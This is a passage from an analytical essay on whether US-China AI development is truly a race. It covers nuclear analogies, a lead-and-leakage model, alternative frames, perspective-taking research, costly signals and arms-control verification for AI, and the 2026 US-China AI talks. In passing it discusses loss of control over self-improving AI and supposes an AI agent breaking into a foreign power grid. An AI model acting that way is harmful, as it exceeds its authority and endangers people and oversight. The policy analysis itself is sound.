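Four cases cannot show how often governments are wrong about races, partly because historians are more likely to write about mistaken estimates, such as the missile gap, than about correct ones. The cases also include errors in both directions. An official in 1970 who had learned from the missile gap to distrust alarming reports about the Soviet Union would have been badly wrong about its biological weapons.

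### Where the comparison with AI fails

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Critics of such comparisons, like Scharre in his case against the arms race label, point to AI's many civilian uses and the large role of private companies. AI is also largely software and changes faster than institutions can respond, and there is no agreement about its dangers like the one that followed the bombing of Hiroshima.

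Hatz still thinks the comparison is useful, because it can supply concepts and warnings even where nuclear policies can't be copied. Toby Ord, one of the researchers in the review, studied how Soviet spies got secrets out of the Manhattan Project. He concluded that even an AI project as secure as Los Alamos would have rivals close behind it, leaving little time for safety work at the end. That is another reason to doubt that careful companies could build a lead and use it for safety work. Hatz also describes the Baruch Plan of 1946, an American proposal to put atomic energy under international control. The Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to preserve American dominance, and China could see an AI treaty that preserved the American lead in the same way.

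Several of the differences make a mistaken belief about AI harder to correct than the belief in a missile gap was. Satellites could count launchers, which was most of what American planners needed to know. They can also find large data centres, but a photograph of one does not show what the models inside can do. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists cites Missy Cummings, an AI expert, who warns that a country could easily fake an advance and lead others to spend heavily on matching it. These problems apply mainly to secret systems, since anyone can test a released model. Biological weapons may be a closer comparison for military AI than missiles are, because a state can hide weapons work in laboratories that also do civilian research.

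AI also differs from earlier weapons races in having commercial demand. The Manhattan Project's only customer was the government, and a president could have closed it. AI companies sell to businesses and the public, so much of their investment would continue even if every government stopped believing in a race. But that investment is less wasteful if the belief proves false, because a data centre built out of fear of China can still run a hospital's software, while a surplus missile has no other use.

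The dangers also arise at different stages. When the Allies learned the truth about Germany, they still had months in which they could have decided not to use the bomb. Those who fear losing control of advanced AI think that building or testing the system could cause disaster before anyone decides to use it as a weapon. If they are right, a government that took as long to discover its mistake as the Americans did over the missile gap might discover it too late.

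## How policymakers can test the assumption of a race

The Americans took four years to correct their belief in a missile gap, partly because nobody had agreed in advance what would count as evidence against it. A government that wants to find out sooner whether it is wrong about an AI race could use a simple procedure:

1. Write the frame down in a sentence or two, in words its supporters would accept.
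2. List what has to be true for the frame to hold.
3. For each assumption, say what evidence would count against it, and only then look for that evidence.
4. Describe the same situation in a rival frame.
5. Work out which policies make sense in both frames and which depend on one of them.

These steps turn reflective distance into a task that one official can carry out and another can check. No manual contains this exact list, but its parts come from older work. Donald Schön and Martin Rein's *Frame Reflection* (1994) examines policy disputes that persist because the two sides disagree about what the problem is. In an argument over homelessness, for example, one side may see a shortage of housing and the other a failure of mental health care, and each can accept the other's figures without changing its mind. Schön and Rein thought that people could sometimes resolve such disputes by examining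 their own frames while they worked on the problem. They also thought that nobody can judge frames from outside all of them, which is why the procedure compares the race frame with a rival frame rather than with a neutral description.

The practice of listing assumptions comes from intelligence work. The CIA's *A Tradecraft Primer* collects techniques for handling ambiguous information and the limits of the human mind. One is the key assumptions check, in which analysts list and question what they have taken for granted in interpreting the evidence.

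### The Action Plan's opening claim

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan is a good text to practise on because it assumes a race in its opening lines. It says that the United States is in a race for global dominance in AI, and that the country with the largest AI ecosystem will set the world's standards and gain economically and militarily. It also compares this contest to the space race. These claims justify hurry only if at least four things are true.

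| Assumption | What would count against it |
|---|---|
| The race has a finish line | Nobody can name an achievement after which the loser could no longer catch up |
| A lead lasts | Rivals match each advance within months |
| Going faster widens the lead | The rival's lag stays about the same when the leader speeds up |
| Hurrying serves the country that hurries | The expected harm from hurried systems is greater than the gain from having them first |

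The evidence on whether China is racing is mixed. Even if it is racing as fast as it can, the United States gains by hurrying only if the other assumptions hold.

The space race ended when astronauts walked on the Moon. Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn’t Real*, find no such endpoint in AI, where military capabilities keep accumulating. In their view, a country could win permanently only by using a temporary lead to conquer its rival, destroy the rival's ability to do AI research, or threaten it with annihilation. They want officials who have this in mind to tell the public.

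Supporters of the Plan could fairly easily drop the idea that the race has a finish line. A company can lead its market for twenty years and grow rich without ever winning for good, and the Plan's language about ecosystems and standards suggests a similar kind of lead. But the case for the Plan would then depend on that lead lasting.

### How long a lead lasts and what speed adds to it

In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering. The company said little about its methods, but the release proved that the approach worked at scale, and competitors redirected their research towards it. DeepSeek released R1 four months later. As another example of leakage, Arbel and Tokson cite the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which Google published in 2017 and OpenAI used to overtake Google. If the two governments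 came to believe they were in a real race, they would presumably also steal more.

Some technological leads have lasted for decades, including those in stealth aircraft and in the machines that print the most advanced chips. Arbel and Tokson attribute this to the factories, capital and unwritten know-how that these industries need, whereas ideas in AI spread through papers, products and people who change jobs. But AI also needs chips, and an American lead in chips could last much longer than one in models.

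Even a short lead has some value. If Chinese models are always six months behind, American companies alone have each new ability for six months. That is little time to dominate a market, but it might be plenty for a military operation. Officials who defend the second assumption should therefore explain how they would use those months.

Leakage also limits how much a leader gains by speeding up. Suppose the leader improves at speed v and the rival's own research improves its position at speed u. By copying, the rival also closes a share k of the remaining gap each month. The gap settles at (v − u)/k, where copying offsets the difference in speed. The rival is then (1 − u/v)/k months behind.

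If the rival closes an eighth of the gap each month by copying the leader, and would advance at a quarter of the leader's speed without copying, it stays six months behind.

| The leader's speed | The rival's lag |
|---|---|
| Half the present speed | 4 months |
| Present speed | 6 months |
| Twice the present speed | 7 months |
| Twice the present speed, and the rival doubles its own research | 6 months |

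The lead stays under eight months no matter how fast the leading country goes. Doubling its speed adds one month to the lead, and both countries then reach any dangerous level of AI in about half the time. If the rival becomes alarmed and doubles its own efforts, the extra month disappears.

Arbel and Tokson go further, writing that acceleration by the leader often helps competitors to catch up. Their examples don't quite support this. They show that a leader's progress speeds up everyone behind it, but a rival can speed up and still be just as far behind. In the example, going faster never shrinks the leader's lead, but it adds very little to it.

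R1 followed o1 by four months, and in 2026 observers put the best Chinese models about half a year behind the best American ones. The gap grew only slightly during a period in which American progress sped up a great deal, as METR found at Anthropic. But both figures are rough, since the first comes from a single pair of models and the second from general impressions. The third assumption therefore looks doubtful but has not been refuted.

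### Racing and having a reason to race

A rival's hurry does not prove that officials should hurry too, though they often treat it as proof. In *AI as a Trojan horse race*, Grace (2026) imagines chess champions playing fiercely at an event where all the prizes are for checkers. The champions are certainly playing chess, but anyone who copies them to win a prize is making a mistake.

Her main image is of several cities, each hauling a huge wooden horse through its gates before its enemies haul in theirs. The horses may contain treasure or enemy soldiers. Citizens who see another city hauling in its horse learn nothing about what is inside, so they have no new reason to want one in their own city.

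Grace thinks the difference matters because people use the race to justify moving fast despite great harm to others, and to justify giving up on persuading rivals to slow down, since the rivals' incentives supposedly make them immovable. Both justifications require racing to be in the racers' interest. If the rivals have merely misjudged their interests, someone might be able to talk them out of racing.

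Grace's image of the Trojan horse fits best where the damage falls mainly on whoever hurries, as when an army fields a weapon that fails in battle. The soldiers in the original horse burned only Troy. If soldiers from one city's horse would go on to burn every other city, a city would be no safer for leaving its own horse outside. Tan's model has this kind of shared catastrophe, and the prospect of it does not slow states that are sure their rivals won't stop.

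Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has compared the risks and come to the opposite conclusion, writing in a passage that Arbel and Tokson quote that the military must accept that moving too slowly is riskier than imperfect alignment. He is at least making the right comparison, because he considers what speed would do to the United States and not only what China is doing. Under the procedure, he would also have to say what evidence would change his mind, such as a certain number of serious failures in exercises.

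### Could a short lead be decisive after all?

Recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, could make a lead of a few months decisive. Arbel and Tokson take this possibility seriously but expect diminishing returns, as in most technologies. They also expect shortages of hardware and electricity to slow the process, and rivals to catch up soon after their own systems start improving themselves.

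This answer depends heavily on the diminishing returns. If AI capability doubles every year, a country six months ahead is about 1.4 times as capable as its rival. If it doubles every month, the same country is 64 times as capable. The rival may well reach the same point six months later, but it could be defenceless until then. So the leakiness of AI research, Arbel and Tokson's best argument about the present, would be much less reassuring if progress became explosive.

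The evidence also supports their position less than it did when they wrote in May 2026, because AI is now speeding up Anthropic's research. But a pace that nearly doubles in a year is still far from capabilities that double every month.

Officials who argue that a lead in AI would be decisive because AI could improve itself make it harder to justify hurrying. The faster AI improves itself, the less time people have to notice that it is going wrong. Officials would have to show that the United States could keep control of such a system, and the companies that would build it are unsure whether that is possible.

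### Could speed make the world more stable?

*The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) presents conflicting views on whether speed is dangerous. The political scientist Sarah Kreps thinks the most dangerous time is the period before AGI, when states cannot tell how far their rivals have got or what they intend. She compares it to 1945–1962, when similar uncertainty led to crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. In her view, faster development would shorten this period. AGI might then help governments simulate crises and see how a rival would interpret their moves, so that fewer wars began by misunderstanding.

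In the same collection, Miles Brundage argues that speed makes developers cut corners. AI companies used to hold back some finished models for many months. By 2025, they reported allowing a few days to a few weeks for outside testing. Brundage concedes that better safety processes may explain some of the change, but he does not think they explain all of it.

Kreps assumes that governments can follow each other's progress through published test results and signs of how much computing power each is using. Most of the benefit she describes comes from this openness, which countries could have without racing. A race would probably make openness harder, because a government that believes a small lead is decisive has a strong reason to hide its progress.

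Shortening a dangerous period also leaves governments worse off if they halve its length but more than double the yearly chance of a war. Kreps assumed in 2025 that full AGI was 15 to 30 years away, which leaves a long period to shorten. Brundage expected computers to do almost all economically valuable computer work better and more cheaply than people by the end of 2027. If his forecast is closer to the truth, the period of ambiguity will be short anyway, and moving faster would remove little of it.

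### What other frames reveal and hide

An official who doubts that AI development is a race still needs another way to describe it. Four alternatives are in common use, and each draws attention to different facts.

| Frame | What it reveals | What it hides | What an official would measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race | Who is ahead | Dangers that speed creates | The gap between the best models |
| Security dilemma | How defensive steps look from abroad | Rivals that want to expand | How the rival interprets American moves |
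| Competition in adoption | Whether armies and firms use AI well | Sudden leaps at the frontier | How many units and firms use it, and with what results |
| Stag hunt | How much depends on what each side expects | Rivals that would gain by racing alone | How likely the rival is to hold back |
| Ordinary technology | The costs and benefits of particular rules | Disasters that nobody can undo | Accidents, prices and compliance costs |

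*Fear Factor* (Glaser, 2024) distinguishes greedy states, which want more than they have, from insecure ones, and the two can require opposite policies. The usual advice for dealing with a greedy state is to deter it with a stronger military and clear signs of resolve. Against an insecure state, the same measures may increase the fear that makes it dangerous. A rival can also be both greedy and insecure. Security in Context's *How to Disrupt Feedback Loops of War in Beijing and Washington* raises the worry that neither China nor the United States has purely defensive intentions. If so, simply replacing the race frame with the security dilemma would be another mistake.

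Arbel and Tokson come closest to treating AI as an ordinary technology. They consider an American lead worth having, but no different in kind from a lead in any other industry, and they point out that governments weigh costs and benefits when they regulate prescription drugs, cars and toxic chemicals. That approach suits most uses of AI, but it suits superintelligence badly, because building superintelligence could be catastrophic in a way that building cars could not. Arbel and Tokson seem to recognise this, since they call building it before anyone can make it safe a form of collective suicide.

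### Policies that survive a change of frame

Officials do not have to settle which frame is right before they act, because some policies make sense in several of them.

| Policy | If there is a race worth winning | If there is not |
|---|---|---|
| Protect AI models from theft | Preserves the lead | Keeps dangerous models away from criminals |
| Build power stations and data centres | Adds computing power | Serves ordinary customers |
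| Require a month of testing before release | Costs a little of the lead | Prevents some accidents |
| Restrict chip exports | Slows the rival | Loses sales and encourages the rival to make its own chips |
| Remove safety rules to gain time | Gains some time | Adds danger for no benefit |
| Field AI weapons before full testing | May give an advantage in a war | Endangers troops and alarms other countries |

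Protection against theft, more electricity and a short period of testing make sense whether or not there is a race. The case for export controls, weaker safety rules and hurried weapons programs depends much more on there being one. This division is simplified, since even without a race export controls might keep chips from a state that would misuse them, and a month of testing could be too long a delay if progress became extremely fast.

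A policy that fails under one assumption may still be worth adopting if that assumption is probably wrong. Suppose that removing a safety rule gains 6 points if there is a race worth winning and loses 4 points if there is not. Removing the rule is then worthwhile if the chance of such a race is above 40 per cent. Nobody can measure these quantities accurately, but an official who wants to remove the rule should be willing to name a probability and explain where it comes from, rather than just say "we are in a race", which suggests that the probability is 100 per cent.

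### Do assumption checks improve judgement?

Intelligence agencies have taught such methods for years, mostly without finding out whether they work. *Effects of task structure and confirmation bias in alternative hypotheses evaluation* criticises agencies for adopting them because they look sensible and seem better than nothing. It reports two studies of a related technique, the analysis of competing hypotheses, in which analysts list several explanations and mark in a grid how well each piece of evidence fits each one. The first study suggests that the standard layout, with evidence in rows and hypotheses in columns, may work less well than the reverse. *Correcting Judgment Correctives in National Security Intelligence* argues that even the claim that an imperfect technique is better than nothing is probably wrong.

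The evidence in favour of structured analytic techniques is thin. RAND's *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community* describes a preliminary review of 63 intelligence publications, 18 of which mentioned using a structured technique. Those 18 covered a broader range of possible outcomes than the others. But the analysts who chose to use a technique may already have been more careful, and the broader range does not show that their analyses were more accurate. Some of the 18 still left their key assumptions unclear.

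There is better evidence that taking time to think changes what people choose. *Shooting from the Hip*, by Brian Rathbun, Caleb Pomeroy and Joshua Kertzer, reports a time-pressure experiment, a survey of thinking styles, a text analysis of American foreign-policy leaders in the Cold War and a case study of Ronald Reagan. People tended to favour retaliation and deterrence when they judged quickly and intuitively, and diplomacy when they thought carefully. A procedure that makes officials stop and write down their reasoning might therefore make them more conciliatory. That is useful if the threat is imaginary, but it would not have helped against a real one in 1972, when the Soviet Union was about to break a treaty on biological weapons.

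Officials also can't count on a committee to correct their errors. In three large experiments by Kertzer and other colleagues, groups were just as prone as individuals to several biases that favour hawkish policies, and diverse groups did no better than uniform ones. In another of their experiments, groups started with a higher estimate of an adversary's resolve than individuals did and changed it less when new information arrived. It would probably be wise for each official to write down the assumptions, and the evidence against them, alone before the meeting.

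### When imagining the rival's view backfires

Comparing frames involves thinking about how the situation looks from Beijing. Ken Booth and Nicholas Wheeler call this skill "security dilemma sensibility", the ability to see that a rival may be acting out of fear and that one's own conduct may have caused it. Experiments suggest that it can make matters worse, even though it seems an obvious remedy for a race that nobody wants.

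In 2016, Joshua Kertzer, Ryan Brutger and Kai Quek ran matching survey experiments on the Chinese and American publics. *Perceiving a Competitor* (Abbe, 2026), a US Army War College monograph, describes the results. Respondents read about a military confrontation in the South China Sea or near Hawaii. In both countries, they saw their own side's actions as defensive and the other side's as aggressive, and the Chinese judged American intentions more harshly than the Americans judged Chinese ones.

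The researchers asked some respondents to think first about how the other side saw the situation. This made Americans more willing to answer a conciliatory step with one of their own. But Chinese respondents took the American step as a sign of weakness, and the exercise made more of them want to escalate in reply.

The respondents were members of the public, not officials, though Kertzer found in an analysis of 162 paired experimental treatments that scholars exaggerate how differently political elites and ordinary people make decisions. The age of the data is a bigger problem, because American opinion of China worsened after 2016, and the share of Americans who called it an enemy peaked at 42 per cent in 2024. Abbe suspects that Americans might now react more like the Chinese respondents.

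Explaining the security dilemma to people does not seem to help much either. Bell and Quek (2025), in *How Intractable is Security Dilemma Thinking?*, surveyed Americans and Chinese in early 2020 and again in mid-2023. They prompted respondents to consider facts that should, in theory, calm them, including the two countries' economic ties, their nuclear weapons, and the way each side's fear feeds the other's. None of the prompts easily reduced the sense of threat. This suggests that understanding the theory may not be enough to make officials feel less threatened.

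People may also try to understand a rival's fears and get them wrong. Landau-Wells (2024), in *Effort versus accuracy*, ran an experiment with 839 people in the United States. Half rated nine kinds of possible harm to explain why they thought climate change or illegal immigration was dangerous. The others guessed how worried people would rate those harms. Guessers who shared the worry did better than chance, but those who didn't share it did not, although they were evidently trying. Thinking about the worried people's emotions first did not make anyone significantly more accurate. By analogy, an American official who regards American AI as harmless will struggle to work out why it frightens people in Beijing.

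Whether perspective-taking helps seems to depend on whether people already see the other side as a competitor. Abbe describes a study in which students in Zhejiang, China, sent money to a partner in a game. Taking the partner's perspective made them send more when the game was cooperative and less when it was competitive. But perspective-taking can also help in competition. In a simulated arms race with Canadian participants, pairs who both took each other's perspective reached more peaceful outcomes, while pairs with more emotional empathy reached fewer. JOP Blog's *Perspective Taking Through Partisan Eyes* reports that asking Americans to take a foreign leader's perspective raised support for international treaties, mainly among independents and moderate Republicans.

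There is almost no evidence on AI itself. In a pilot with 42 readers from a LessWrong Telegram channel, about half first imagined being an American president who learns that a Chinese AI has begun to improve itself rapidly. They then gave a mutual pause in AI development a 19 per cent chance, compared with 13 per cent in the other group. However, 38 per cent of them had just authorised a military strike on China in the scenario. Each group had only about twenty people, so this is very weak evidence.

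The Zhejiang result suggests that officials should first test the assumptions about leads and speed, which they can do without guessing what anyone in China thinks. If they imagine China's view while they still take the race for granted, they will probably imagine a competitor and may become more alarmed. For the remaining assumptions, Abbe recommends "perspective seeking", which means collecting information about how the rival actually sees things and revising one's beliefs to fit. An official could start with what Chinese planners write for each other and how they reacted to earlier American moves.

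*Correcting Judgment Correctives in National Security Intelligence* calls for experiments and forecasting tournaments to find out which methods improve judgement. Policymakers could test the assumption of a race in the same way. An official who thinks that speed widens the American lead and a colleague who disagrees could each write down how many months Chinese models will lag behind American ones in a year's time if American laboratories keep accelerating. They would have to agree beforehand on how to measure the lag, and at the end of the year at least one of them would probably have to explain why their forecast was wrong.

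## What changed beliefs need before states can slow down

If forecasts like this one convinced everyone in Washington that racing was a mistake, the American government might still be unable to slow down, because it would not know whether the Chinese government had reached the same conclusion. This is the main objection to relying on reflective distance, and it applies even if both governments have changed their minds.

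In the game with the accident, a government should hold back only if it is more than two-thirds sure that its rival will too. If both governments privately want to stop, but each thinks there is only a 50 per cent chance that the other does, both will race.

Better spying does not solve the problem. If an American spy discovers Beijing's doubts, Washington knows that Beijing would like to stop. But Beijing still sees only a 50 per cent chance that Washington would like to stop too, so Beijing will race. Washington can work this out, so it has to race as well. If a Chinese spy then discovers Washington's doubts, each government knows what the other wants, but neither knows that its own doubts have been discovered. Washington may therefore still expect Beijing to race out of fear.

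To stop safely, the two governments need their doubts to be common knowledge, meaning that each knows about the other's doubts and knows that the other knows about its own. A public exchange can achieve this if each side believes the other, but a government that plans to race also wants to look peaceful. Both sides therefore need assurance, meaning evidence or arrangements that let each safely believe the other will hold back.

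### What talking can reveal

The easiest way to offer assurance is to make a promise. Katzke and Futerman describe a conditional one, in which a state commits to hold back if its rival does. In a stag hunt, this is enough if the rival believes it. But a state that breaks such a promise mainly loses credibility, and Katzke and Futerman accept that no realistic commitment could outweigh a threat to a state's survival. An aggressive government can make the same promise just as easily, so the rival learns little from hearing it.

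Direct talks are better at conveying facts. If an AI agent from an American company broke into a Chinese power grid, Beijing would need to know within hours whether it was under attack. A real attacker would also claim it was an accident, so an American phone call would help most if it came with something Chinese engineers could check, such as the agent's logs or a way to shut it down. Sharing this would be embarrassing and might reveal a few secrets.

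Unofficial dialogues bring together scientists and former officials, who can admit doubts that a serving diplomat cannot. Joseph Rotblat, who had left the Manhattan Project, helped found the Pugwash conferences for this purpose in 1957, and the International Dialogues on AI Safety have served a similar purpose for Chinese and Western AI researchers since 2023. Such meetings cost little, and participants can work out in advance what an inspection would involve. But a rival learns from them what the experts think, which may differ from what their government will do, and a government can mislead the other side by choosing who attends.

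Governments also use outsiders to repeat official positions. In October 2026 China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, told a visiting American columnist and a co-chair of the Asia Society that the two countries should jointly keep AI under human control. The state news agency published his remarks that day in *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (Xinhua, 2026), and the Americans learned nothing about any private doubts Beijing may have had.

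### Signals that cost something

The political scientist Andrew Kydd, in *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005), argues that a state can earn trust by making a sacrifice that an untrustworthy state would be unwilling to make. The two payoff tables for the arms race give an idea of how large the sacrifice must be, assuming that the rival holds back if it sees the sacrifice and races otherwise. A government that fears the accident gets 0 points if both race and 4 if both hold back, so it would give up as many as 4 points to be trusted. A government that sees no danger of an accident gets 2 points if both race and 5 if it races alone, so it would give up as many as 3 points to fool its rival.

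If sending a signal loses a government between 3 and 4 points, its rival can therefore tell whether that government is peaceful or aggressive. An aggressive government can fake a signal that loses it fewer than 3 points, and a peaceful government would not send one that loses it more than 4.

Costly signals fail if the prize for racing alone is large enough. A government that values racing alone at 20 points would give up as many as 18 to fool its rival, so it could gain by copying any signal that a peaceful government would be willing to send. Belief in a decisive strategic advantage therefore makes costly signals less convincing and raises the amount of trust each side needs.

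In AI, a convincing signal would require a government to give up computing power, time or secrecy. Anthropic's delay of its next model was too short to prove much, and it came from a company rather than a government. Washington allows Nvidia to sell H200 chips to China, but this is a poor signal because an American company profits from the sales. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying that Chinese buyers have ordered few of the chips anyway. A government would reveal more by opening one of its largest data centres to the rival's engineers.

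### Small steps that a government can take back

In *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962), the psychologist Charles Osgood proposed a less risky way to start. One side announces a small concession, carries it out on schedule and invites the rival to reciprocate. The concession must be visible to the rival and leave the first side able to defend itself. If the rival reciprocates, the next concession can be larger. If the rival takes advantage, the first side resists and goes no further.

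A state needs much less trust to slow down if it can return to racing. Suppose both states in the game with the accident are racing, and one holds back for the first tenth of the period as a trial. It loses 0.2 points during the trial. If the rival responds, both hold back for the rest of the period, which is worth 3.6 points. If not, the first state returns to racing. The trial is worthwhile if the chance of a response is above about 6 per cent. If the state could not return to racing, the chance of a response would need to be about 37 per cent.

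In June 1963 President Kennedy announced that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other states did not. Less than two months later the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning such tests. The three countries had been negotiating for years, so the announcement only partly explains the treaty. Gorbachev took a similar step in 1985 when he halted Soviet tests, but the United States kept testing.

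A rival can fake a response by giving up something it no longer wanted, or by cooperating only until the other side has taken a bigger risk. For a trial to carry little risk, the first state also needs time to see the response and then make up the lost ground. If AI capability doubled every month, even a short trial could be dangerous.

### Why arms control is rare

A verified agreement requires less goodwill, because each side can check what the other is doing and respond to cheating. It could therefore work even in a prisoner's dilemma. Such agreements are unusual, however, and *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that this is because inspectors who check for cheating may also learn things that would help their own side win a war. The common explanation, that states fear secret cheating, is not enough because a state can always prove that it is not cheating by letting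 inspectors in.

A deal therefore needs monitoring that is good enough to deter cheating but doesn't reveal so much that the monitoring side would rather exploit what it has learned than keep to the deal.

Their model gives a formula for the first requirement. Let λ (lambda) be the chance that a secret weapons programme succeeds in a given period, and τ (tau) the chance that the other side detects it if it has not yet succeeded. The programme costs k, success is worth G more than being caught, and S is the most that the other side can offer as a reward for compliance. If future payoffs count as much as present ones, cheating does not pay when

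[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ λG − k

The left side is the reward a cheater can expect to lose, and the right side is the expected gain from cheating, less its cost. With S at 10, k at 1, G at 40 and λ at 10 per cent, monitoring has to catch a secret programme at least 22 per cent of the time. The required detection rate rises to 44 per cent if G rises to 60, and to 63 per cent if G stays at 40 but λ doubles to 20 per cent. Belief in a decisive advantage raises G, and faster AI research raises λ, so both make a deal on AI harder to monitor.

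States can sometimes check compliance with an arms limit using spies and satellites, without inspectors. Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships, which took years to build and were hard to hide. They reached no such deal on aircraft, because a factory could switch from civilian planes to bombers. Inspectors could have checked the factories, but Britain refused to admit them. It feared that inspections would reveal how low its military stocks had fallen, and that France would then stop relying on Britain's promise of help against Germany.

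The same problem can make an innocent state look guilty. Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, but it kept obstructing the most intrusive inspections. The office that had hidden the weapons also guarded Saddam Hussein. The United States was trying to overthrow him, and the CIA had placed agents in earlier inspection teams. American officials took the obstruction as evidence that Iraq still had something to hide. Coe and Vaynman conclude that without this trade-off there would have been no war in 2003. That conclusion is too strong, because the United States also had other reasons for wanting Saddam gone.

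Negotiators can sometimes design an inspection that reveals less. For the 1987 missile treaty, the Americans devised a sensor that showed whether a missile leaving a Soviet factory was a banned type, without revealing the technical details of permitted ones. A neutral third party could also inspect both sides and report only whether they were complying, but both would have to trust it.

Coe and Vaynman's three settings account for almost 40 per cent of the world's arming over two centuries, so the trade-off matters, but it cannot be the whole explanation. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* points out that both sides must first be open to a deal in principle. According to New Books Network's (2026) summary, Vaynman's later book on arms control finds that uncertainty caused by domestic political change, such as a new leader, can provide that opening. Governments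 must also be willing to act on what inspectors find. Britain and America complained repeatedly to Gorbachev after 1989 about the Soviet biological weapons programme, but it outlived his government.

### What inspectors could check in AI

According to Katzke and Futerman, *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) argues that arms control for technologies with both civilian and military uses is most likely to succeed if inspectors can easily tell the two apart and if the technology is not closely integrated into the rest of a country's economy and armed forces. AI as a whole meets neither condition, but Katzke and Futerman think that a project to build superintelligence would meet both, because it would need enormous data centres that do not yet serve the rest of the economy.

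That was easier to believe in 2024, when Katzke and Futerman wrote, than it is now. The companies closest to superintelligence pay for their research by selling AI to businesses and governments, and the same kinds of chips can train new models or run existing ones for customers. Katzke and Futerman also concede that inspection would become harder if developers could spread training over many sites or needed much less computing power.

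Proposals for checking AI cover everything from buildings to finished models.

| What to check | How | What else it could expose | Possible now? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the large data centres are | Satellite images and electricity use | Very little | Yes |
| Where the chips are | Sales records, visits and location checks built into chips | Where a country keeps its computing power | Partly |
| Whether chips are training a model or running one | Monitoring devices attached to the chips | Commercial and military work | Not reliably between rivals |
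| How a developer trained a model | Inspectors rerun parts of the training from saved records | The model and the methods behind it | Only as research |
| How dangerous a model is | Outside testing | Weaknesses that an attacker could use | Yes for released models, otherwise with the developer's help |

Yonadav Shavit's *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposes that chips occasionally save a copy of the model they are training. Inspectors could later check whether the training the developer reported would have produced that copy. Mauricio Baker and colleagues, in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), describe six largely independent approaches that rely on security features in chips, separate monitoring devices and people such as whistleblowers. They warn that engineers have yet to build or thoroughly test much of this technology.

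At present, the two governments could verify a limit on the number of very large data centres much more easily than a limit on what happens inside them. But limiting the number would be a crude way to slow AI, because better methods let developers do more with the same chips.

The trade-off between proof and secrecy may also be worse for AI than for missiles. Inspecting a missile may reveal its weaknesses, but an inspector with access to a model's weights could copy the whole model. A device that reported only whether a training run exceeded an agreed size would avoid this, much as the missile sensor did, but each side would have to be sure that the other had not tampered with it.

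Katzke and Futerman's case for imperfect checks amounts to a lower G in Coe and Vaynman's formula, because the danger of superintelligence reduces the gain from successful cheating. This reasoning holds for a government that fears losing control of its own system, but one that expects to keep control will see a large gain from cheating and will need much closer monitoring.

### The American and Chinese talks of 2026

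When Xi Jinping visited Washington in September 2026, the US and Chinese governments agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and set up a channel for reporting serious incidents. They met again in Shenzhen in November. No published agreement from either meeting limits how fast either country develops AI.

| Subject | American account | Chinese account | In writing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue | "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", to meet by November | "AI Dialogue", to meet in November | Yes, in separate texts |
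| Incident channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" | Yes, in separate texts |
| Human control | No major military operation without a human involved | AI should stay under human control | Military agreement known from Bessent's interview |
| Wider rules | Trump opposes global regulation | Xi calls for coordination on safety | No agreement |

*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) quotes the two September texts, which are nearly identical except for the name of the technology. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House said both sides had agreed to call it "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred term. The Chinese text calls it AI. The difference in wording is small, but common knowledge requires both sides to be sure that they have agreed to the same thing.

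The channel resembles the Cold War hotline and could stop an accident from turning into a confrontation, but its rules are still unclear. Berkowitz reported that nobody had said which incidents would count. Two days before the Shenzhen meeting, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement of who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. Setting up a telephone line is easy, so it is weak evidence of either government's intentions. Using it to report an embarrassing incident that the other side would not have discovered would be much stronger evidence.

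In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he also expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, and that the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems" (*US-China AI cooperation and competition*, ChinaTechNews.com, 2026). There was no commitment to slow development (*US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China*, ChinaTechNews.com).

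The most substantial announcement came after Shenzhen, in a CNBC interview. Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed that AI should not carry out major military actions on its own, AsiaOne reported. Neither side has explained how the agreement would work, as Udinmwen (2026) observes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. An inspector would also struggle to check compliance, since the same drone can fly with or without a person approving its targets.

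The two leaders still disagreed in public about rules. In Shenzhen, Trump opposed global regulation that could constrain AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Xi may be sincerely worried, but a country that is behind could also want rules that bind the country ahead, so his words are weak evidence of concern. The same applies to *共促全球人工智能健康有序发展* (2026), a Chinese commentary that Qianlong republished in October. It urges both countries to abandon zero-sum thinking and expresses hope that the dialogue will reduce misperceptions.

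Washington was cooperating on incidents but still treated AI as a race. Three days before the leaders met in Shenzhen, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centres that Chinese companies rent. Bessent said afterwards that American laboratories needed to keep their lead because this was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models.

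The meetings may still matter later. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs in September, but cited analysts who thought the new working groups could keep disputes from escalating. Xinhua's *China, U.S. reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (2026) adds that the two militaries agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. In Osgood's terms, these are first steps, and their value depends on whether larger ones follow. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

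### Can the two countries make AI safer without slowing down?

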